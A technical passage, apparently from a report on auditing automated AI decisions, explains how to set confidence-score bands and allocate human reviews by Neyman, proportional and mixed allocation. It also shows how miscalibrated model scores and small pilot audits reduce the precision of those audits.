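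Comparing methods requires a more detailed version of the invented population. The table below splits each of the five original bands in two, with scores spread evenly within each row. The error rates of the original bands stay the same.

| Confidence score | Decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 and over | 30,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 to 0.995 | 30,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 10,000 | 5% |
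| 0.925 to 0.95 | 5,000 | 8% |
| 0.90 to 0.925 | 5,000 | 12% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 3,000 | 17% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 3,000 | 23% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 2,000 | 30% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 2,000 | 40% |

The next table compares methods for making four bands. The last two columns give the reduction in variance compared with a simple random sample. These figures leave out the finite-population correction, and the Neyman allocation uses the true error rates.

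| Method | Edges | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 12% | 26% |
| Equal count | 0.996, 0.992, 0.960 | 8% | 34% |
| Dalenius–Hodges | 0.980, 0.925, 0.815 | 12% | 36% |
| k-means | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 13% | 33% |
| Best for Neyman | 0.995, 0.97, 0.90 | 12% | 38% |

Under proportional allocation, the method of setting boundaries hardly matters, except that equal counts does worse than the others. It uses three of its four bands for decisions with error rates of 5% or less, and puts everything from 5% to 40% in the last one. Under Neyman allocation, equal width is the worst choice. It puts 90% of the decisions in one band, so the organisation cannot review decisions with a 0.5% error rate less often than those with a 12% error rate. K-means has a milder form of the same problem, with 80% of decisions in the top band.

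The Dalenius–Hodges rule works surprisingly well even though its assumption fails. Scores are densest near 1, where errors are rarest, so the rule puts edges close to the best positions. The result depends on the width of the classes, however. The table uses classes 0.005 wide. With classes 0.05 wide, two of the three edges fall at 0.95, so the organisation gets three bands instead of four. Gunning considers the arbitrary choice of classes a real drawback, but acknowledges that small shifts near the best edges make little difference to the variance.

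A computer can also search for the best edges directly. Ten rows and four bands allow only 84 combinations. If all 100,000 decisions had different scores, there would be about 167 trillion, but *dynamic programming* avoids checking them one by one. It finds the best two bands for every stretch of the sorted list that starts at the top, uses those answers to find the best three, and so on. *An optimisation algorithm applied to the one-dimensional stratification problem* lists several other approaches, including random searches and genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidates by combining and altering them. Most of this work minimises the variance of the sorting variable itself, so an auditor would have to replace that objective with $\sum_h W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$.

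One method designed for yes-or-no outcomes relies less on the scores. *Learning to Sample* (Walenz, Sintos and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many items in a database pass an expensive test, such as a lawyer's judgement that a document is relevant. The method tests a sample of items, trains a classifier on the results, and uses the classifier's scores only to order the items. It then tests some more items to help an algorithm choose the band edges and quotas together. A stratified sample drawn to that design gives the estimate. Walenz and colleagues report that the method generally beat using sampling or a classifier alone, and held up well with poor classifiers.

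### Methods for skewed amounts

An audit of losses may sort claims by size, which makes it more like the business surveys that the classical methods were designed for. A few huge values can then make the Dalenius–Hodges rule place the boundaries badly. Baillargeon and Rivest sort 284 Swedish municipalities into five bands by the value of their real estate. The rule divides the range of values into 50 equal-width classes, most of them empty, and puts 43 of them in the top band. It needs a sample of 41 municipalities to reach a standard error of 5% of the mean, compared with 28 for a method that Gunning and Jane Horgan published in 2004.

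The Gunning–Horgan method puts the edges in geometric progression. With $L$ bands, edge $h$ is

$$b_h=x_{\min}\left(\frac{x_{\max}}{x_{\min}}\right)^{h/L},$$

so each edge is the same multiple of the one before. However, its advantage in this example disappears once the three largest municipalities go into a group that the survey measures in full. With four bands for the rest, Dalenius–Hodges needs 19 municipalities and the geometric method needs 24.

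Pierre Lavallée and Michel Hidiroglou's 1988 algorithm includes a band in which every item is audited from the start. It begins with arbitrary edges and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the sample needed for a given precision. Users have found that it can converge slowly or not at all, and that the answer may depend on the starting edges. Gunning found that edges in geometric progression were usually a better starting point than the default, which puts an equal number of items in each band.

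In *Strata Boundary Determination*, Winkler compared the Dalenius–Hodges rule with three alternatives on 1,106 skewed business records, and the rule did worst overall. He attributes this to its simplifying assumptions that cases are evenly spread within bands and that the finite-population correction is negligible. His samples had fewer than 20 records each, many of them selected with certainty, so the result is weak evidence about an audit that reviews 1% of decisions.

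The geometric method also suits error probabilities, although it was not designed for them. For rare errors, the best Neyman edge is the geometric mean of the neighbouring error rates, and in a geometric progression each edge is similarly the geometric mean of the values on either side. Applied to error probabilities from 0.5% to 40%, the formula puts three edges at about 1.5%, 4.5% and 13.4%. These edges produce the best four bands in the comparison, though the decisions with a 1.5% error rate only just fall on the correct side of the first edge. The formula fails if the smallest estimated probability is zero, as it will be when a model reports 100% confidence, so an organisation would have to set a minimum above zero. Gunning also left out populations of percentages when testing the method because they did not suit it, so it would be wise to compare the result with other edges.

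### More bands and thinner bands

Each extra band helps less than the one before. For the detailed version of the population, with the best edges for Neyman allocation, the gains are:

| Bands | Cut in variance | Reviews for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1,660 |
| 2 | 30% | 1,150 |
| 3 | 36% | 1,070 |
| 4 | 38% | 1,030 |
| 5 | 39% | 1,020 |
| 10 | 40% | 1,000 |

The original five bands, with their round-number edges, cut the variance by 38%, as much as four bands with the best edges. Two bands split at 0.95 provide three quarters of the gain from ten bands. The approximation for narrow bands explains why adding bands helps less and less. The excess variance over the minimum is inversely proportional to the square of the number of bands, so doubling the number removes about three quarters of the remaining excess.

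The older literature gives conflicting advice about the number of bands because the best number depends on how well the sorting variable predicts the result. Winkler finds that when the two are identical, the best design has so many bands that each one outside the fully measured group contains only two sampled cases. Gunning quotes the textbook writer William Cochran, who expected little benefit beyond six bands unless the correlation between the two exceeds 0.95. In the invented population, the correlation between error probability and verdict is about 0.37, far below that threshold, so a few bands are enough for an audit of verdicts.

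More bands can make the estimate worse if the audit is small. Liu and colleagues tested 2, 5 and 10 score bands with proportional allocation when people judged only 5% of the items. The table shows the reduction in mean squared error compared with using no bands. The scores for the first three rows came from the Qwen judge, and those for the last row came from AutoAIS.

| Dataset | Judgements | 2 bands | 5 bands | 10 bands |
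|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 32 | 15.9% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 143 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 13.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 100 | 30.3% | 37.7% | 36.0% |
| AttributedQA, RTR-2 | 50 | 35.1% | 59.7% | 63.5% |

HelpSteer3 is the exception because using ten bands for each of its four kinds of task spread 100 judgements across 40 bands. With a minimum of two per band, 30 bands got exactly two judgements and the other ten shared the remaining 40, so the quotas could no longer follow the band sizes closely. Using five bands per task avoided most of this problem. With Mistral's scores, five bands gave slightly better estimates of average preference than ten on all three preference datasets. On AttributedQA, which had no task groups, ten bands beat five for all 19 systems.

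Bands with few reviews harm the standard error more than the estimate. With the minimum of two reviews in a band where 10% of decisions are wrong, there is an 82% chance that the verdicts agree and the estimated variance is zero. When they differ, the estimated variance is far too high. These errors average out over many audits, but an organisation has only one, and will usually report too small a margin of error.

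Fogliato and colleagues advise making as many bands as possible, which is sound when there are plenty of reviews. They used ten throughout, a number they call arbitrary. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten bands, with fewer for small budgets. For an audit of 1,000 decisions like those in the invented population, using ten bands instead of five would save about 16 reviews, so there is little reason to add the extra bands unless they are useful for something else.

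### Scores that pile up on a few values

Language models asked to state their confidence tend to repeat a few round numbers. If 40% of decisions have a score of exactly 0.95, no boundary can separate them. Boundaries chosen to put the same number of decisions in each band may then coincide, leaving fewer bands than planned.

Software can hide the problem by splitting tied decisions between bands. Liu and colleagues sort items by score and cut the list at fixed ranks, so a cut can fall in the middle of a tie. Splitting a tie at random neither raises nor lowers the average error. As a check, they gave every item the same score and broke all the ties at random, and the average error was within 0.1% of the error without bands in every configuration. In a small audit, such a split wastes reviews because each half needs its own minimum number.

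It is better to give a very common score its own band and merge rare scores with their neighbours. Ties also make the search for edges easier. In the audit simulations by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 could state only whole-number probabilities from 1 to 100, which leaves at most 99 places for an edge. With four bands, there are at most 156,849 combinations of edges, few enough for a computer to check them all. If most decisions share one score, another feature may divide them usefully. The type of decision is an obvious candidate, because the assigned grade predicted mistakes well in the relevance judgements that Merlo and colleagues studied.

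### Edges at an operating threshold

Some edges have a purpose beyond precision. Suppose an organisation automates every decision in the invented population but is thinking of sending those with scores under 0.80 to staff. It needs to know the error rate on each side of 0.80, so it should put an edge there. If the edge were at 0.85 instead, the band below it would mix decisions that would go to staff with decisions that would stay automated.

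Placing an edge at a required threshold loses little precision. If one of the three edges must be at 0.80 and the other two are chosen optimally, Neyman allocation cuts the variance by 37.1%, compared with 37.7% for the best four bands. Making up the difference takes about 11 extra reviews per 1,000. A threshold at 0.90 loses no precision, because the best four bands already have an edge there. The same reasoning applies to keeping last year's edges to compare band error rates between years, unless the model has changed so much that the old bands no longer separate good decisions from bad ones.

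### Choosing edges before the verdicts

An auditor who moves the band boundaries after seeing the verdicts can greatly raise or lower the estimate. Suppose reviewers check 347 of the 60,000 decisions in the original top band and find three mistakes. Each reviewed decision represents about 173 decisions, so the estimate is roughly 519 wrong decisions. If the auditor then draws a separate band around each mistake, the estimate depends on how wide those bands are. It falls to 3 if each band contains only the mistake, and rises to about 1,040 if each extends almost to the nearest reviewed decision on either side. In both cases, the verdicts within every band agree, so the estimated standard error is zero.

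An auditor can make a milder version of the same mistake unintentionally by trying several sets of edges and keeping the one with the smallest standard error. This procedure favours edges that happen to separate the model's errors from its correct decisions in the sample, whether or not they would do so in another sample.

The model's scores are safe to use for setting band edges because they exist before any review, and so are verdicts from earlier audits. Fogliato and colleagues require the predictions used for banding to be independent of the verdicts used for the estimate. When they adjusted a model's scores to match observed accuracy, they used a random half of each dataset and estimated accuracy on the other half. An organisation with no earlier verdicts can use the scores as they are, even if miscalibration puts some edges in poor places.

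## What happens when the confidence scores are miscalibrated?

Miscalibrated scores can make an audit less precise in three ways. The band edges may be badly placed. The scores may also rank cases in the wrong order, so that each band mixes decisions that are nearly always right with decisions that are often wrong. And an organisation that has no verdicts yet, and so must set its quotas from the scores, may assign reviews to the wrong bands. The weighted estimate remains unbiased in all three cases because selection within each band is still random, but the loss of precision differs greatly between them, and a remedy for one problem may not help with another.

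The variances below leave out the finite-population correction unless the text mentions it.

### Overconfident scores in the right order

An overconfident model can still rank its decisions correctly. Suppose every score in the invented population moved halfway to 1, so that 0.98 became 0.99 and 0.80 became 0.90. Bands that each hold a fixed number of decisions would keep the same decisions, because they depend only on the ranking. But if the bands had fixed edges at 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the top band would grow from 60,000 to 65,000 decisions and the lowest band would be empty.

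The damage is small in this case. In the detailed version of the population, the four remaining bands have error rates of 1.2%, 6.6%, 20% and 35%, still far apart. Neyman allocation using the true error rates would have only 3% more variance with these four bands than with the original five.

A stronger distortion increases the variance more. If every score moved nine tenths of the way to 1, 90,000 decisions would score 0.99 or more and the other 10,000 would score between 0.95 and 0.99. Only two bands would remain, and the variance would be 21% higher than with the original five.

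An organisation can prevent this loss by checking how the scores are distributed before it sets the band edges, which requires no reviews. If most decisions score above 0.99, it can put several edges above 0.99, as long as those scores still differ.

### Scores in the wrong order

Suppose instead that a random half of the decisions in the invented population had their scores shuffled among themselves. The bands would keep their sizes, but half of each band would be a random mixture with a 5% error rate. Each band's error rate would move halfway to 5%, giving 3%, 4.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and 20%.

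Most of the gain from banding would disappear. Compared with a simple random sample, proportional allocation would cut the variance by 3% instead of 13%. This gain depends on the squared distance between each band's error rate and the overall rate, so halving every distance leaves a quarter of the gain. Neyman allocation with the new error rates would cut the variance by 11% instead of 38%.

The shuffle would also make the old Neyman quotas of 347, 228, 174, 140 and 111 out of date, and keeping them would give 2% more variance than proportional allocation.

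Adjusting the scores' values can't repair a bad ordering. A correction that turns every 0.99 into 0.97 treats all the decisions with that score alike, so it can't separate the good ones from the bad. Separating them requires new information about the cases, such as the type of decision or the output of another model.

### Quotas from the wrong error rates

Score-based allocation can go wrong even when the bands are excellent. Suppose the invented population has the same bands as before, but their average scores imply error rates of 0.1%, 2.5%, 7%, 14% and 30%. The implied overall error rate is then 3.3%, while the true rate is 5%. The overconfidence is worst in the top band, where the true error rate is ten times the implied one.

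To find what this costs, write $a_h=n_h/n$ for the share of reviews that band $h$ gets and $a_h^*$ for its share under Neyman allocation. The variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac1n\sum_h\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{a_h}.$$

By Neyman's rule, $W_hS_h=a_h^*\sum_k W_kS_k$. Substituting this and dividing by the smallest possible variance, $(\sum_k W_kS_k)^2/n$, gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{\operatorname{Var}_{\min}}=\sum_h\frac{(a_h^*)^2}{a_h}.$$

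The result is equivalent to the penalty in Neyman's proof, but calculating it requires only the two sets of shares, not the audit size. Singh (2026) states it for two groups in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, a study of how to choose training examples when one group is rare. If the best split is equal and one group gets only a fraction $\gamma$ as many cases as the other, the formula becomes $(1+\gamma)^2/4\gamma$. Giving one group half as many cases raises the variance by 12.5%, a quarter as many raises it by 56%, and a tenth as many roughly triples it.

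For the invented population with 1,000 reviews, the formula gives the following.

| Confidence score | Implied error rate | True error rate | Score-based quota | Neyman quota | $(a_h^*)^2/a_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and over | 0.1% | 1% | 165 | 347 | 0.730 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2.5% | 4% | 272 | 228 | 0.191 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 7% | 10% | 222 | 174 | 0.137 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 14% | 20% | 181 | 140 | 0.107 |
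| under 0.80 | 30% | 35% | 160 | 111 | 0.077 |
| All | 3.3% | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.242 |

The variance is 24% above the optimum, and the whole increase comes from the top band. Under Neyman allocation, each entry in the last column would equal the band's share of the reviews, so the top band's entry would be 0.347. The other four bands get more reviews than they would at the optimum, so they contribute slightly less variance.

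Even so, these quotas give 11% less variance than proportional ones. The standard error is 0.61 percentage points, compared with 0.64 for proportional allocation and 0.54 for Neyman allocation. The tenfold mistake about the largest band therefore removes most of the gain from Neyman allocation.

Overconfidence harms the allocation because it is uneven across bands. If the scores understated every band's error rate tenfold, the variance would be only 0.4% above the optimum, since the ratios between the bands' standard deviations would hardly change. If they understated only the top band's rate tenfold, the variance would be 33% above the optimum.

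Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, because no band's standard deviation can exceed 0.5. If the scores implied a 50% error rate in the top band and were right elsewhere, the variance would be 73% above the optimum, which is the most that overstating that band's error rate could add. The harm from overconfidence has no such limit. If the implied error rate in the top band were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, with the other implied rates as in the table, the band would get 59 reviews and the variance would be 2.5 times the optimum.

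### When proportional allocation would have been better

An organisation can't know how far it is from the optimum, but it can always fall back on proportional allocation. Dividing the two variances gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{prop}}}=\sum_h v_h\,\frac{W_h}{a_h},\qquad v_h=\frac{W_hS_h^2}{\sum_k W_kS_k^2}.$$

Here $v_h$ is band $h$'s share of the variance under proportional allocation. These shares add up to 1, so the ratio is a weighted average of $W_h/a_h$, each band's proportional quota divided by its actual quota. In the example, $W_h/a_h$ is 3.6 in the top band (600 reviews against 165) and below 1 in all the others. The ratio therefore depends on how much of the variance comes from the top band.

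The next table keeps the score-based quotas of 165, 272, 222, 181 and 160 and changes the true error rates.

| True error rates | Top band's share of the proportional variance | Variance compared with proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in the top band | 14% | 0.89 |
| 1.3% in the top band | 18% | 1.00 |
| 3% in the top band | 33% | 1.49 |
| 5% in every band | 60% | 2.40 |

In the first three rows, the other bands have the error rates of the invented population. The two variances are equal when $S_h^2=0.0128$ in the top band, which is an error rate of about 1.3%. This break-even point is close to the original example. Score-based allocation is better if the top band's true error rate is lower than that and worse if it is higher.

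At 3%, the variance is 49% above that of proportional allocation and 35% above that of a simple random sample, so the organisation would have done better to ignore the scores. If every band has a 5% error rate, the scores contain no information about errors. The variance is then 2.4 times that of proportional allocation, and the standard error rises from 0.69 to 1.07 points.

An organisation cannot tell from its scores which row of the table describes its situation, because the scores, bands and quotas are the same in all four rows.

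### How overconfident are current models?

The measurements by Choi and colleagues suggest that the error rates implied by confidence scores are often far off, at least on exam questions. The most overconfident model on MMMU-Pro had a mean confidence 59.6 points above its accuracy. Mean confidence can't exceed 100%, so the model must have been wrong on at least 59.6% of the questions. No model's accuracy was below 27.2%, so this model's mean confidence was at least 86.8%.

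Quotas based on miscalibrated scores would resemble the last row of the table. When a model is wrong on more than half of its answers, the true standard deviation is likely to be near 0.5 in most bands, so proportional allocation is almost optimal. But stated confidences of 99% and 87% imply standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.34, so auditors using these scores would review answers in the 87% group at more than three times the rate of those in the 99% group, even though the true standard deviations are probably similar.

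Choi and colleagues also divided the scores into ten equal ranges and averaged the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, weighted by the number of answers. This average, called *expected calibration error*, was 10.8 points on MMMU-Pro for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated model on both sets of questions. The model's overall gap was 10.1 points. The two figures would be equal if the model were never underconfident in any range, so nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence.

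On the text questions in MMLU-Pro, answers with higher stated confidence were usually more accurate, although several models were strongly overconfident. Those models' scores would still have been useful for sorting answers into bands, even where they would have been a poor basis for deciding how many answers to audit in each band.

These results don't apply directly to insurance claims or content moderation, because exam questions are chosen to be hard, whereas an automated process may consist mostly of easy cases. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a band that is right 99% of the time can't be overconfident by 10 points. The quotas for such a band depend on whether the implied error rate is 1% or 0.1%, which can't be determined from an average gap over a whole exam.

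### Score-based quotas tested on human verdicts

Liu and colleagues tested such quotas on their four datasets, with the same ten score bands and budgets as before. They set the quotas using standard deviations implied by the automatic scores and compared them with a baseline of proportional allocation.

The calculation requires more than the average score when verdicts have three possible values. A score of 0.5 can mean a certain tie, which implies no variation, or equal chances of a win and a loss, which imply a standard deviation of 0.5. The researchers therefore used the judge's separate probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss. They added the variation in scores between items in a band to the uncertainty about each item.

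| Dataset or system | Scores | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, RTR-2 | AutoAIS | −49.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | −7.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | −3.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | Mistral | −0.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen | +2.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, average preference | Mistral | −0.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, average preference | Qwen | +3.9% |
| AttributedQA, RTR + rerank | AutoAIS | +51.3% |
| AttributedQA, Post + rerank | AutoAIS | +71.7% |

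Both extremes come from the same automatic checker and 1,000 questions, with the same kind of human verdict. RTR-2 did well because the low scores correctly indicated that there was little to learn from its five lowest-scoring bands.

For Post + rerank, the mistake was at the other end of the scale. AutoAIS gave answers in the highest-scoring band scores of almost 1, but people found the evidence adequate for only 77% of them. The true standard deviation was 0.423, close to the maximum, but the scores implied one close to zero, so the band's quota fell from 25 reviews to 5. With the finite-population correction for the band's 100 answers, its contribution to the variance rose more than sixfold, in proportion to the change from $1/25-1/100$ to $1/5-1/100$.

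For RTR + rerank, setting quotas from the scores cancelled the gain from banding. The squared error was 51% above the baseline with score bands and score-based quotas, and would have been 48% above it without bands.

Miscalibrated scores can also reduce the gain from Neyman allocation without eliminating it. For HelpSteer3, the standard deviations implied by Qwen's scores were wrong, and using them to set quotas lost about a third of the 11.1% saving possible with the best quotas. When people judged 5% of the items, the gain was only 2.6%.

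Quotas based on overconfident scores also make the reported margin of error less reliable. With 100 judgements on Post + rerank, Liu and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 85.5% of the time. When a band gets few reviews, the verdicts often all agree by chance. In the invented population, reviewers who check 165 items from the top band, which has a 1% error rate, have a 19% chance of finding none of its 600 mistakes. With the Neyman quota of 347, the chance is 3%.

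### What happens when scores become more or less extreme

To test whether overconfidence causes the harm, Liu and colleagues artificially changed only the scores. They raised each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This sharpens the probabilities when $T$ is below 1 and softens them when $T$ is above 1. A probability of 0.8 for a yes-or-no outcome becomes 0.94 at $T=0.5$ and 0.67 at $T=2$. The bands stayed the same, so only the quotas changed.

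Sharpening at $T=0.5$ increased the squared error in 26 of 27 configurations (the 19 AttributedQA systems and eight combinations of preference target and judge). Softening at $T=2$ reduced it in 20. The configurations aren't independent, because many share questions or human judgements, but 26 out of 27 is still a clear pattern.

Softening improved calibration in 20 configurations and moved the quotas closer to proportional in 25. These two effects are hard to separate. In one of the preference configurations, the error fell even though calibration became worse, so better calibration can't be the only reason softening reduces error.

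In the invented population, softening at $T=2$ raises the implied error rates from 0.1%, 2.5%, 7%, 14% and 30% to 3.1%, 13.8%, 21.5%, 28.7% and 39.6%. Their average gap from the true error rates, weighted by band size, grows from 1.7 to 5.1 points. But the quotas become 398, 265, 158, 104 and 75, and the variance falls from 24% above the optimum to 4% above it.

Softening works here because it reduces the differences between the bands' implied standard deviations. With the original scores, the ratio of the lowest band's standard deviation to the top band's was 14.5, when it should have been 4.8. Softening reduces the ratio to 2.8, which is too small, but an allocation somewhat too close to proportional adds little variance.

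Softening is an incomplete safeguard because a score of exactly 1 stays at 1 for any $T$. A band in which every decision has that score therefore still has an implied standard deviation of zero. The scores alone also don't show how much softening is enough.

### Recalibrating with earlier verdicts

An organisation that has audited the same process before can replace the error rates implied by the confidence scores with the rates reviewers found in each band last time, or it can fit a smooth curve from score to observed error rate. The new rates correct each band's audit quota and help set the band edges, but they can't distinguish between decisions with the same score.

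In 2024, Fogliato and colleagues concluded from tests on image classifiers that calibration and accurate predictions of the model's errors were key to very precise estimates. That conclusion covers their whole method, including the bands and the use of predictions to correct the estimate, so it doesn't isolate how calibration affects quotas. Neyman allocation helped only sometimes in those tests, and the results from Liu and colleagues suggest why. Good quotas require knowing where verdicts vary, which a score may not show even if it is accurate on average.

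Fairly rough recalibration is enough to set quotas. Suppose last year's audit of the invented population used proportional allocation and reviewed 600 decisions in the top band, where the true error rate is 1%. Reviewers would expect to find six mistakes. If by bad luck they found only two, they would estimate the error rate at 0.33%. Provided the estimates for the other bands were right, quotas based on that figure would give an audit estimate with only 7% more variance than the optimal quotas would. Finding no mistakes would be a problem, because the top band would then get no reviews at all, but the chance of that is about 0.2%.

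Quotas based on old error rates also work well if the process changes. Suppose the quotas were optimal last year and the top band's error rate has since tripled to 3%. The variance is now 7% above the new optimum but still 6% below that of proportional allocation. If the quotas had been based on the implied error rate of 0.1% for the top band, the variance would now be 49% above that of proportional allocation. A realistic starting estimate for the top band therefore matters more than an up-to-date one.

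### Asking a second model

Another remedy is to measure each case's difficulty with a different model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller, cheaper model to plan the audit of a larger one. The small model answered every question ten times. If all ten answers agreed, the question was probably easy, and if they were scattered, it was probably hard.

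The procedure turns this disagreement into bands and quotas. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one band. The rest go into four bands of equal size, ordered by *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Within each band, the researchers took the average share of answers that matched the most common one and treated it as a guess at accuracy. If that average is $q_h$, the quotas are proportional to

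$$W_h\left(\sqrt{q_h(1-q_h)}+0.75\right).$$

The square root is the band's implied standard deviation. Adding 0.75 means a band still gets reviews when the small model's answers always agree.

The experiment used a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to plan audits of one with 9 billion on MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 exam questions. The table shows the mean squared error as a percentage of the error for a simple random sample, averaged over budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 reviews. All the allocations used the same bands.

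| Allocation | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional to the square root of band size | 86.3% |
| Second model's uncertainty | 83.7% |
| Oracle | 82.8% |

The second model's quotas came close to the oracle, although some of that closeness may be luck. With 100 reviews, their error was 80.7%, compared with 85.7% for oracle allocation, and no allocation can truly beat the oracle by that much. Each result comes from 3,000 simulated audits, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly three points before averaging. Chance would not easily explain the advantage over proportional allocation, but the small gap to the oracle isn't reliable.

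The experiment doesn't show that a second model gives better quotas than the audited model's own confidence, because it didn't compare them. A second model helps most when its mistakes differ from the first model's. If both are confidently wrong about the same unusual insurance policy, the top band will still get too few reviews. Zeli Liu and colleagues found that the token-by-token uncertainty of the small and large models was only moderately correlated, and that on many questions one was confident and the other was not. Such disagreement can expose overconfidence, but it can also send reviews to cases that are hard only for the small model.

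The method also requires the second model to process every case ten times. For 3,000 exam questions, that may take few resources compared with human review. For 100,000 decisions, it means generating a million extra answers to plan an audit of 1,000.

### Mixing in proportional allocation

The simplest protection is to average the score-based quotas with the proportional ones, which survey statisticians call a *mixed allocation*. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* (Rebecq and Merly-Alpa, 2018) reports that France's statistics institute, INSEE, commonly uses an equal mix of proportional and Neyman allocation in its business surveys. The purpose there is to avoid giving sampled firms very unequal weights. An auditor would mix for a different reason, because the standard deviations may be wrong.

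In the invented population, an equal mix of proportional allocation and the score-based quotas gives 382, 236, 161, 121 and 100 reviews across the five bands. Its variance is only 0.9% above the optimum, compared with 24% for the score-based quotas alone. Proportional allocation reviews too many decisions in the top band and the score-based quotas too few, so the two errors largely cancel. The closeness to the optimum is partly luck, but the errors will generally offset each other when the top band is overconfident.

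The mix also comes with the same guarantee as the average of quotas for two purposes. Its share for band $h$ is $m_h=\tfrac12(a_h+W_h)$. Since $a_h$ can't be negative, $m_h\ge\tfrac12W_h$, and therefore

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{mix}}}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{prop}}}=\sum_h v_h\,\frac{W_h}{m_h}\;\le\;\sum_h 2v_h=2.$$

However wrong the scores are, an equal mix can never more than double the variance of proportional allocation. If the proportional quotas have weight $\alpha$ in the mix instead of one half, the same argument gives a limit of $1/\alpha$. (When people review a large part of the population, the finite-population correction lowers both variances by the same amount, and the ratio can be slightly above the limit.)

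The next table shows the variance compared with proportional allocation for several mixes of the same score-based quotas.

| Weight on proportional | 1% in the top band | 3% in the top band | 5% in every band | Limit for any error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.49 | 2.40 | none |
| One quarter | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.56 | 4 |
| One half | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.22 | 2 |
| Three quarters | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
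| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Best possible | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.00 | |

The limits in the last column hold for any score-based quotas. For the quotas in this example, the limits are lower because the top band keeps some of its reviews. The variance of the equal mix here is at most 1.57 times that of proportional allocation, whatever the true error rates are.

If the other bands are as in the invented population, an equal mix beats proportional allocation as long as the top band's true error rate is below about 4.6%. The score-based quotas alone beat proportional allocation only if that rate is below 1.3%, and they beat the mix only if it is below about 0.4%.

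Mixing makes the estimate less precise when the implied error rates are exactly right. In the invented population, averaging the true Neyman quotas with the proportional ones raises the variance by 8% and the standard error by about 4%. These increases are small compared with the losses in the table, but an organisation with good evidence about its error rates has less reason to accept them.

A weight of one half is convenient but not always best. Rebecq and Merly-Alpa show that the variance changes very little near the Neyman end of the range, and they use this to choose a weight that makes the survey weights more equal with little loss of precision. Their method needs the Neyman quotas to be roughly right, so an auditor can't use it to decide how much to distrust the scores. When the scores are overconfident, the table supports a weight between one half and three quarters. An organisation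 whose model has never been audited might choose three quarters.

Mixing the two allocations would have limited the damage in the worst AttributedQA result, Post + rerank. Averaging the proportional quota of 25 and the Neyman quota of 5 gives 15 reviews in the highest-scoring band. That band would then have contributed 1.9 times as much to the variance as under proportional allocation, instead of 6.3 times.

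The quotas from the second-model experiment are already a mix of this kind. Adding 0.75 to every implied standard deviation is the same as giving the proportional quotas a weight of

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+\sum_h W_h\sqrt{q_h(1-q_h)}}.$$

The sum can't exceed 0.5, so the proportional quotas get at least 60% of the weight. Zeli Liu and colleagues also tried other added constants. Values of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gave squared errors between 83.7% and 84.0% of that for a simple random sample, while 2 and 5 gave 86.2% and 87.6%. These results support a wide range of mixes, but they don't show how the second model's quotas would have done alone, because even the smallest constant gives the proportional quotas at least half the weight.

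Their constant of 0.75 would be too large for a more accurate model. In the invented population, the average implied standard deviation is 0.115, so adding 0.75 would give the proportional quotas a weight of 87%. The variance would then be 14% below that of proportional allocation, compared with 28% below for an equal mix. Choosing the weight directly is safer than copying a constant from an experiment with much higher error rates.

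A minimum quota of half the proportional allocation for every band gives the same guarantee as an equal mix, that $W_h/a_h$ can't exceed 2 in any band. In the invented population, this rule raises the top band to 300 reviews and divides the other 700 among the remaining bands according to the scores. If the top band's error rate is 1%, the variance is 1.3% above the optimum. If the error rate is 3%, the variance is about the same as under proportional allocation, whereas the equal mix's variance is 9% lower.

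## Can a pilot audit show where the remaining reviews should go?

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation $S_h$ of each band, and values derived from the confidence scores may be badly wrong. An organisation with no earlier verdicts can instead review a few cases in every band as a *pilot*, estimate each $S_h$ from the verdicts, and divide the remaining reviews by Neyman's rule. This *two-stage allocation* works well when the pilot is large, but a small pilot can make the audit worse than it would be with no pilot, especially where errors are rare.

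### Ten reviews and no mistakes

Suppose the organisation starts with ten reviews in each band of the invented population, leaving 950 of its 1,000 reviews. In the top band, where 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that all ten reviewed decisions are right is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. If they are, the estimated error rate and standard deviation are both zero. Neyman's rule then gives the band no more reviews, and the audit counts all 60,000 of its decisions as correct when 600 are wrong.

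The second band, with a 4% error rate, has a 66% chance of the same result. In 60% of pilots neither band shows any errors, so the audit misses 1,400 of the 5,000 mistakes. The reported margin of error doesn't reflect this, because a band whose verdicts all agree adds nothing to the estimated variance.

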